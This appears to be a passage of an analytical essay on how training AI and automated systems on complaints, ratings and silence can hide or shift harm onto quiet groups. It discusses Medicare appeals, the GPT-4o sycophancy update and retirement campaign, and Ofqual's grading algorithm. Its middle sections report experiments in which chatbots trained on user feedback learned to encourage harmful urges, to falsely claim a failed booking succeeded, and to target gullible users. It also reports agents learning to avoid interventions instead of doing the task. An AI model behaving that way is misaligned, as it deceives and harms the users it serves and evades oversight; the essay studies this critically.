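The chance that a silent person was harmed is the share of the group that is both harmed and silent, divided by the share that is silent for any reason. In group A, 400 of the 500 harmed people and all 9,500 unharmed people say nothing, so the chance is 400/9,900, or about 4.0 per cent. In group B, it is 960/9,960, or about 9.6 per cent.

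Before anyone could complain, the estimated harm rates were 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. A's silence lowers the estimate by about a fifth, while B's lowers it by less than a twenty-fifth and is almost uninformative. Silence would prove that a person was unharmed only if every harmed person complained. If none did, the formula would return the original harm rate.

In practice, some complaints also come from people the system did not harm. Suppose that one in 200 unharmed people complains in each group. A now sends about 148 complaints and B sends 85. About a third of A's complaints are unfounded, compared with more than half of B's. B's share is higher only because so few of its harmed people complain. A developer who investigated the complaints might wrongly conclude that people in B complain carelessly and start to discount what they say.

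*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) includes unfounded reports in its method for finding systems that harm a particular group. It shows that inferring a group's harm rate from reports requires estimating or assuming how often harmed and unharmed members report. Suppose a group sends one and a half times its proportional share of reports, and its unharmed members report at the average rate for the whole population. If its harmed members report at twice that average, half the group has been harmed. If they report at five times the average, 12.5 per cent of the group has been harmed.

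### Silence as a training habit

Some learning algorithms treat silence as evidence about their own behaviour. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Many trainers rewarded good moves and ignored bad ones, so their silence meant that the dog had gone the wrong way, whereas silence from a trainer who only punishes mistakes means that the dog did well.

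Their model describes a trainer's habits with two numbers. One, μ⁺, is the probability that she stays silent after a move she thinks is right, and the other, μ⁻, is the same probability for a move she thinks is wrong. She also misjudges a move with probability ε. The chance of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct move, and
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect one.

A trainer who mostly gives rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. She would then stay silent after 14 per cent of correct moves and 86 per cent of incorrect ones. If the dog initially thought a move equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence should lower its estimate that the move was right from 50 to 14 per cent. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ were swapped, the same silence should raise the estimate to 86 per cent.

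An algorithm that assumes the wrong habit therefore learns the opposite of what the trainer meant. To avoid this, Loftin and his co-authors wrote a second version that works out the trainer's habit as it learns. It uses explicit rewards and punishments to identify the right moves in some situations, then checks how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves there. In a study with mostly experienced dog trainers, this version learned the task perfectly in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version that ignored silence because it assumed trainers respond equally often to right and wrong moves.

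The method works less well for a population, partly because habits vary with the people recruited. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions with volunteers, some of them from dog-training forums. The trainer mostly gave rewards in 125 sessions, responded to most moves, right or wrong, in 93, mainly punished mistakes in 6, and rarely responded in 3. Paid workers recruited online to train the same dog responded to most moves in 85 per cent of sessions and mostly gave rewards in 14 per cent. An algorithm that had learned the volunteers' habits would often have misread the paid workers' silence.

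The people a complaints desk deals with rarely respond to anything. In the model, if nobody sends praise or makes a mistake, group A has a μ⁻ of 0.80 and group B has one of 0.96, while μ⁺ is 1 for both. Loftin and colleagues would class both groups as inactive, which was the rarest habit in their volunteer sessions but may be the most common among chatbot users. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT for remarks such as "thank you" or "revise it". They found signs of dissatisfaction in about 9 per cent and of satisfaction in under 4 per cent. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human annotators about what counted as dissatisfaction.

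Inferring the habit also requires some explicit feedback from the person concerned. If someone has never responded, a developer would have to assume that their habits match those of people who do. For B, that could mean assuming B is as likely to complain as A, and so missing four-fifths of the harm.

### Silence as "good enough"

Another family of algorithms learns from a supervisor who takes over when something goes wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), taught a model car to drive around a track while an expert watched with a controller in hand. As long as the expert didn't intervene, the algorithm labelled the car's driving "good enough", even if she would have steered differently. When she took over, it labelled the previous 15 steps as bad and learned to imitate how she recovered.

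Here the expert's silence contained useful information. A rival method that learned only from the takeovers needed fewer examples from the expert to avoid collisions on a right-hand turn, 223 compared with 311. But its examples were mostly emergency recoveries, and its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier. The car that also learned from the expert's silence had many examples of smooth driving to copy.

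Spencer and colleagues say their approach works when the expert is consistent, and they note that supervising takes alertness. In simulation, the car could not learn from an expert who hardly ever intervened. They leave for future work the case where several experts disagree about what is good enough.

The expert sees everything the car does and can correct it at once, but few people affected by an AI system can do the same. A benefit claimant may see only a figure in a letter, and may need weeks to challenge it. If a system labelled every uncontested decision as good enough, its examples of good decisions would include 400 that harmed someone in group A and 960 that harmed someone in group B. It would then learn from more mislabelled decisions about B, the group it already harms more.

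*MILE* (2025) uses a more realistic model, in which a person intervenes when she expects her own action to improve on the robot's by enough to justify the effort. The harder it is to intervene, the larger that improvement must be. On this view, silence means at most that the harm seemed smaller than the burden of objecting. That is fairly reassuring when objecting takes one click. But an employee who thinks that objecting to a scheduling system could get her fired may stay silent about almost any harm less serious than losing her job. Even this weak conclusion holds only if people know when the system has harmed them.

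Silence is also hard to interpret because people may wait before they object. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real interventions and finds that the quality of a robot's latest action differed little between moments when people took over and moments when they did not. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while. Similarly, a customer might put up with four bad answers from a chatbot and complain about the fifth. A system that treated silence as approval would count the first four as successes.

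A system can also learn to avoid objections without learning to do its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares two algorithms on a simulated landing task. Both learned to avoid interventions, one by landing successfully and the other by staying away from the ground.

### How much could silence hide?

American health insurance shows how little objections can reveal, even when every decision is recorded. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. For some treatments, doctors must first get the insurer's approval, called prior authorization. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed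 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't show whether it played a part in any of these denials.

Insurers reversed 9.3 per cent of all denials on appeal (0.115 × 0.807), and nobody appealed another 88.5 per cent. If people had appealed those as well, the total share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.3 per cent, with every additional appeal failing, to 97.8 per cent, with every one succeeding. Without further assumptions, then, the number of denials that insurers would have reversed lies between about 380,000 and 4 million.

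The gap between the two bounds equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, however many decisions there are. The table shows the same calculation for other figures KFF reports. The figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, are for fiscal year 2022 and cover a much smaller set of services.

| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least in part | Possible share of all denials that would be reversed |
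|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser only | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% to 86% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1% to 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% to 99% |

Insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed, but we cannot assume the same rate for the rest. An appeal takes time, so doctors and patients have reason to pursue the cases they expect to win and drop those where the insurer had a point or another treatment will do. If the unappealed cases were on average no stronger than the appealed ones, the upper bound on the share of all denials that would be reversed if appealed falls from 98 to 81 per cent. If the unappealed cases would have succeeded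 half as often, appealing every denial would have reversed about 45 per cent of them.

The evidence on how carefully people choose which denials to appeal is mixed. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent. If people had been appealing only their strongest cases, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen, but it stayed above 80 per cent every year. This is only weak evidence against careful selection, because the denials themselves may have changed. In traditional Medicare, medical equipment had by far the fewest appeals and the highest success rate, as one would expect if people appealed only when sure of winning. Kaiser, by contrast, had few appeals and a low success rate, but it is an unusual insurer that generally runs its own hospitals. Some strong cases must also go unappealed because the patient is too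 ill to pursue them or has nobody to help.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the information the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked necessary paperwork that the doctor later supplied. The patient may still have waited longer for treatment, so the denial could have harmed her even if the insurer followed its rules.

Success rates also depend on who hears the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, for decisions made in 2025, insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent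 reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this may make Medicare Advantage plans reconsider more carefully. If so, some denials that stand in the other markets would be reversed under Medicare Advantage, and a low success rate is poor evidence that the original denials were sound.

The fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage does not show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment instead of counting individual appeals. We also can't calculate bounds for 2025, because insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number received. An insurer could therefore report that no appeals had succeeded without saying whether anyone had appealed. A proposed federal rule would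 require the missing counts.

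## How does training on feedback treat people who do not complain?

Training on complaints can increase the harm done to people who don't complain, as well as leave it unnoticed. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system to improve a score. If fewer complaints mean a better score, shifting harm from people who complain to people who don't counts as an improvement.

### Moving harm to quiet people

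In the example of groups A and B, one in five of the 500 harmed people in A complains, but only one in 25 of the 1,000 in B. Each harm therefore produces an average of 0.20 complaints in A and 0.04 in B. A system that minimises complaints would allow up to five harms in B to avoid one in A (5 × 0.04 = 0.20).

Suppose that the system flags benefit claims for fraud checks, and that training can make it stricter with some kinds of claim and more lenient with others. The table shows one change that would reduce complaints.

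| | Harmed in A | Harmed in B | Total harmed | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 140 |
| After training | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 120 |

The change spares 300 people in A, which removes 60 complaints, and harms another 1,000 in B, which adds 40. Complaints fall by 14 per cent while total harm rises by 47 per cent. Complaints also become a poorer guide to the harm, with about 18 harmed people for every complaint after training, up from about 11 before.

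B now sends two-thirds of the complaints, so a developer who broke the total down by group might notice a problem. But the algorithm uses only the total, so B's share would not lead it to reverse the change.

Harm shifts in this way only if reducing it for one group increases it for the other. Repairing a fault that affects everyone reduces both harm and complaints. The shift must also lower the total number of complaints. In the table, sparing one person in A harms about 3.3 people in B. If it harmed six, complaints would rise and the algorithm would not make the change. Finally, the system must be able to treat the groups differently, although it doesn't need a record of who belongs to which. A postcode, a first language or a style of writing may be enough.

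A developer who merely fixes the faults that affect group A first leaves group B no worse off than before. The worst case is a group that cannot complain. Harming its members produces no complaints, so a system that minimises complaints would accept any number of harms to them to avoid a single harm to someone in group A.

### Cutting complaints without cutting harm

Developers want training to lower the harm rate, but complaints also fall if the group shrinks or its complaint propensity drops.

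A system can lower complaint propensity by hiding the harm or by making it harder to complain. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might tell customers that a refund is on its way when it isn't, or ask so many questions that they give up before they reach a member of staff. If these tactics halved the complaint propensity in group A, its complaints would fall from 100 to 50, but 500 people would still be harmed.

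A system may also influence what people want. A claimant who hears often enough that nobody reviews appeals may stop wanting a review. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person has lowered to match what she believes she can get. Finally, a system can drive away the people who complain most, which Hirschman called exit, so complaints may fall only because those people have left.

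Training makes a behaviour more common when fewer complaints follow it, whatever the reason, so people who do not complain can go unheard even if nobody designed the system to silence them.

Training on praise creates a further problem. A harm in group B still carries a small penalty, but a harmful answer that earns a thumbs-up is rewarded, so training will tend to produce more of that harm.

### An experiment with simulated users

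*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot answered simulated users, and another language model predicted how those users would rate the answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

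The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples of good and bad answers. Many other methods need someone to compare two answers to the same question, which users rarely do. KTO therefore suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that developers collect for free.

Williams and colleagues built four environments, each with a different way to please users at their expense.

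| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes an urge, such as to take drugs, and wants support for it | Encourage the user to act on the urge |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
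| Political questions | A user's question reveals her opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The booking chatbot avoided complaints in two of the ways described above. It hid the failure, and it tried to change what the user wanted, for example by asking whether she really meant to visit New York in such weather.

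At first, every simulated user rewarded these answers. That is plausible for the hidden booking error but not for therapy talk, because many people value advice they would rather not hear. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who did not. The users' background information described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

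When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the rest. A chatbot gets more approval if it can tell the two groups apart. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 approve only of harmful encouragement and 980 approve only of sound advice. The chatbot would get 980 thumbs-up by giving everyone sound advice, 20 by giving everyone harmful encouragement, and 1,000 by giving each user the kind of response they approve of.

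The effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed the background information that called users gullible, as long as the chatbot could still detect some other difference between users. A chatbot trained on feedback from paid raters has less opportunity to treat people differently in this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

Unlike the silent members of group B, gameable users give feedback, but they don't complain about the harm. Their praise makes harming them more rewarding than harming someone who stays silent.

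### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. In one, they added standard safety examples to the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

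The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, however highly the user had rated them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, a filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the chatbot became harmful anyway by learning from borderline answers that got through.

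Ordinary testing also missed the problem. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on the flattery and toxicity tests, which contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. An average over all users would also hide the problem, since 98 per cent received sound advice.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in practice. Its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose feedback that rewarded harm. They accept that the set-up for action advice is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The main model was small and is now more than two years old. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also became more harmful, but they are far smaller than leading systems. For evidence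 from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

### Does the result hold for other models?

A later experiment suggests that the risk depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four environments, leaving out booking assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable, and Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

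Models targeted gameable users in all three environments, but the relationship between targeting and model size varied. In therapy talk, larger models tended to target these users less. The rank correlation between size and targeting was −0.84, where −1 would mean that targeting fell with every increase in size. In action advice and political questions, larger models tended to target them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

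To explain the difference, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice environment step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from being more harmful. Larger models became less harmful than smaller ones only when the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they also seem better at detecting from a user's tone that she wants approval, and at exploiting that desire.

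This matters for quiet groups because a chatbot is seldom given a label describing a real user. It is more likely to infer what a person is like from how she writes, and in this experiment that kind of cue made larger models more harmful.

The training method may matter as well. Eshuijs and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compared five of the model's own answers to the same message. A harmful answer could earn a reward only if it was one of those five. The earlier experiment used KTO, which drew its good examples from the 10 best of 160 answers to different messages, so a rare harmful answer was more likely to enter the training data.

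Safety training seems to protect a model by making such answers rarer. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. Because they lacked both kinds of training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. A model's first answers also didn't predict how harmful it would become. Three of the Qwen models showed no targeting at first, but one of them ended up worse than the two smallest.

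Half the users in the experiment were gameable, so it doesn't test whether models also single out a minority of 2 per cent. The users were also simulated. A language model supplied the ratings, and a second model often disagreed with it. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to real feedback or to the largest models.

### What Meta's hearts rewarded

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on "Love Reactions", hearts that users can attach to answers from Meta AI. Only about 0.1 per cent of answers receive one. Hearts cluster in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonds with the chatbot, and people often use them to say goodbye.

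Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart, using a million answers marked 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they did not. Silence therefore counted against an answer, whereas in Spencer and colleagues' driving experiment it meant "good enough". If someone used the chatbot only for tax questions and never sent hearts, every answer they received would have been marked 0, however useful it was.

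The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the 0.3 version received 28 per cent more. The answers also became noticeably more cheerful.

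The extra hearts came with lower scores for helpfulness and safety in separate tests, although the middle version lost little helpfulness. The heart predictor also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since few people send a heart after a refusal. When the weight on hearts was too high, the chatbot tended to repeat lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often send hearts when they say goodbye.

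Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. That is some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction among people who send them, but nearly everyone else's satisfaction remains unknown. If the test began from the usual rate, a 28 per cent increase would raise the number of hearts per 1,000 answers from 1 to about 1.3. The chatbot's tone changed for all its users based on reactions to very few answers.

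### Do users approve of conversations that may harm them?

Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, offer evidence about what real users reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really her own, or act in ways she would not have chosen by her own values. They call this disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot against her or writes a break-up message for her to send unchanged.

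The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Clio so that nobody had to read private conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as a match.

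Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent on software development. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs would still produce about 76,000 severe cases daily.

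Sharma and colleagues calculated the share of thumbs-up ratings in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, the share was higher than average in moderate and severe cases.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values often expressed regret, and their conversations had a below-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was still above average in conversations where users had adopted false beliefs. In Felstiner's terms, these users had not named the harm. A man who thinks a chatbot has helped him uncover a conspiracy sees every reason to press thumbs-up.

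Many of these conversations also affected people who could not rate them. The false beliefs Claude encouraged were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In other conversations, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. A wrong answer may hurt the partner most, but only the user, whose side Claude took, can rate it.

### What can ratings from a minority show?

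Users choose whether to rate conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that those who do may not represent other users. Their ratings probably also over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

Only people who rate conversations would contribute ratings to the training data, so they are the right people to study to learn what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward. The study gives good evidence that raw ratings would, on average, favour conversations with disempowerment potential. Claude's training may not have this effect, because developers combine ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using its scores to choose among up to 32 possible answers in each of 360 invented conversations made disempowering answers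 neither much more nor much less common.

The ratings are weaker evidence about what users in general prefer, because differences in who chooses to rate could produce the pattern on their own. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, in both risky and ordinary conversations. In ordinary conversations, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, so half the ratings are thumbs-up. In risky conversations, dissatisfied users are only half as likely to rate as satisfied ones, so two-thirds of the ratings are thumbs-up, even though users like both kinds of conversation equally.

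Selection does not always mislead in this way. If satisfied users were, say, twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones in both kinds of conversation, the kind with the higher share of thumbs-up would still be the one that users liked more. The comparison fails only if that ratio differs between the two kinds, and it may well differ here. Someone who feels attached to a chatbot might hesitate to mark it down, and rating a conversation sends Anthropic its full text, which could deter a user who has described a personal crisis. The study has no information about users who did not rate, so it cannot test either possibility.

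A thumbs-up also applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked or whether she would have preferred a more cautious one. It doesn't show what she thought a month later either.

The same problem affects the trend over time. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, particularly from about June. Claude may have changed, or its users may have started confiding in it more. But as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may also have marked down fewer conversations for them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

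### Why did OpenAI release a flattering model?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how favourable ratings can outweigh a warning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

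Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally positive results. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, also seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable figures. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

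The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later, after monitoring early use and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

An A/B test of average approval would probably have missed a serious harm to a small group even if everyone in it had complained. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 2 per cent of them were as easy to exploit as Williams and colleagues' gameable users, that would be 10 million people. The 2 per cent is an assumption from an experiment, not an estimate for ChatGPT. If all 10 million had turned against the new version, overall approval would have fallen by at most two percentage points, and a slight improvement for everyone else could have offset that. If the flattery had pleased them instead,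 approval would have risen.

Public complaints helped expose the fault, but they came from people who recognised the flattery and objected to it. Other users liked it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about flattery in about 9 per cent of the user discussions it analysed, while some users described constant validation as helpful. Some users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it. People who believed the model's praise were unlikely to report it as a fault.

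OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, to test for flattery, and to give more weight to its expert testers. These measures resemble police patrols, because they do not depend on a harmed user coming forward. OpenAI also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers may spot faults that staff miss, but they want to give feedback, so including them will do little to reach users who never give any.

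## Whose complaints have changed AI and automated systems?

In August 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. School pupils in England had a similar success in 2020, when the exams regulator dropped an algorithm that had lowered their grades. By contrast, the Australian government continued its Robodebt scheme, which sent people debts they did not owe, for about three years after it became a public scandal.

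Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI. But it made decisions about people automatically and left them to object afterwards, so it raises the same question about whose objections count.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI made the new GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and took GPT-4o away from most users. Campaigners posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts over nine days. More than half of the accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest wrote 28.1 per cent of the posts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts up to the end of March 2026.

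About 13 per cent of the posts in Lai's sample made practical complaints. One creative professional had treated the model as a business partner and lost it without notice. Others found GPT-5 less creative and less pleasant to work with. About 27 per cent of posts described an emotional attachment. Some people had named the model, and some said it had helped them through anxiety or depression.

Many campaigners also objected to having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the posts that called the change forced or imposed, 51.6 per cent also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. Lai treats this difference as suggestive, because only 31 posts described the change that way.

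Wu found 22,879 posts that gave explicit reasons for keeping the model. About 37 per cent of these mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the style and quality of the answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. Among posts with a specific demand, calls for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions were more common (46 per cent) than calls to restore or keep the model (42 per cent). These percentages are rough because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

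OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o because of feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay for ChatGPT. They wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI also says this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, the campaigners influenced what OpenAI wanted from its later models as well as getting the old one back.

The success didn't last. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said its newer models had the improvements people had asked for and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In Wu's data, posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

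### How many people wanted to keep GPT-4o?

This question can't be answered by counting posts, because people choose whether to post. Someone who relied on GPT-4o but never used X does not appear in either study, while the most active account in Lai's data appears 79 times. Counting accounts is better, but one person can have several, and Lai did not remove automated ones. Users who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to start a campaign, since they already had the model they wanted.

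OpenAI's 0.1 per cent figure is flawed in a different way, because it measures use of a model to which OpenAI had restricted access. After August, only paying users could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it in place of the default. OpenAI does not say whether its figure is a share of all users or only of those who had the option. If 5 per cent of users had the option, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o.

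Even users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. Wu recounts that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation. For many campaigners, those conversations made GPT-4o worth keeping, so some of them may have stopped using it before OpenAI counted its users. A daily figure also misses people who used the model once a week.

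If 0.1 per cent of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in spring 2025 had wanted GPT-4o, that would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI's percentage is of daily users and its user numbers have changed. To measure support for GPT-4o, OpenAI would have needed to ask a random sample of users, including those on the free plan.

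### Was the attachment itself a harm?

One response to the campaign is that people's attachment to GPT-4o was part of what was wrong with the model. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, report a researcher's warning that tuning a model to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, complaints about losing the model partly result from the fault that the developer ought to correct. The simulated therapy users in the previous section, who rewarded a chatbot for encouraging their worst urges, would presumably have campaigned to keep it too.

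Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times on each model, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores barely differed (8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini), but GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis (8.41 against 9.20). In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, its crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was better at avoiding risky advice (9.70 against 9.28).

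I don't think this shows that the campaigners imagined the difference. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the scale could barely distinguish them, and it didn't measure creativity or shared history. Most campaigners were also probably comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5, not the smaller GPT-5-mini. The crisis scores are more worrying, although they too come from an automated judge and scripted users.

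The concern about attachment also does not settle what OpenAI owed attached users, because losing a chatbot overnight can hurt someone who depends on it, whether or not the dependence was good for her. Both sides could therefore object to the sudden removal in August 2025, and the two weeks' notice in 2026 was at least some improvement. Users whom GPT-4o had misled, and their families, probably had the most reason to want it gone, but they had no comparable hashtag, and many of those users did not know they had been misled.

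### England's A-level algorithm

The British government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, adjusted these estimates with an algorithm. Ministers had directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, and the algorithm relied partly on each school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school with a weak record could therefore get a lower grade than her teacher had estimated because of earlier pupils' results. Smaller schools did better under the method, and many private-school pupils kept their teachers' grades.

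Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39 per cent of the grades that teachers submitted, according to the education magazine Tes. On 17 August Ofqual announced that pupils would get their teachers' grades after all.

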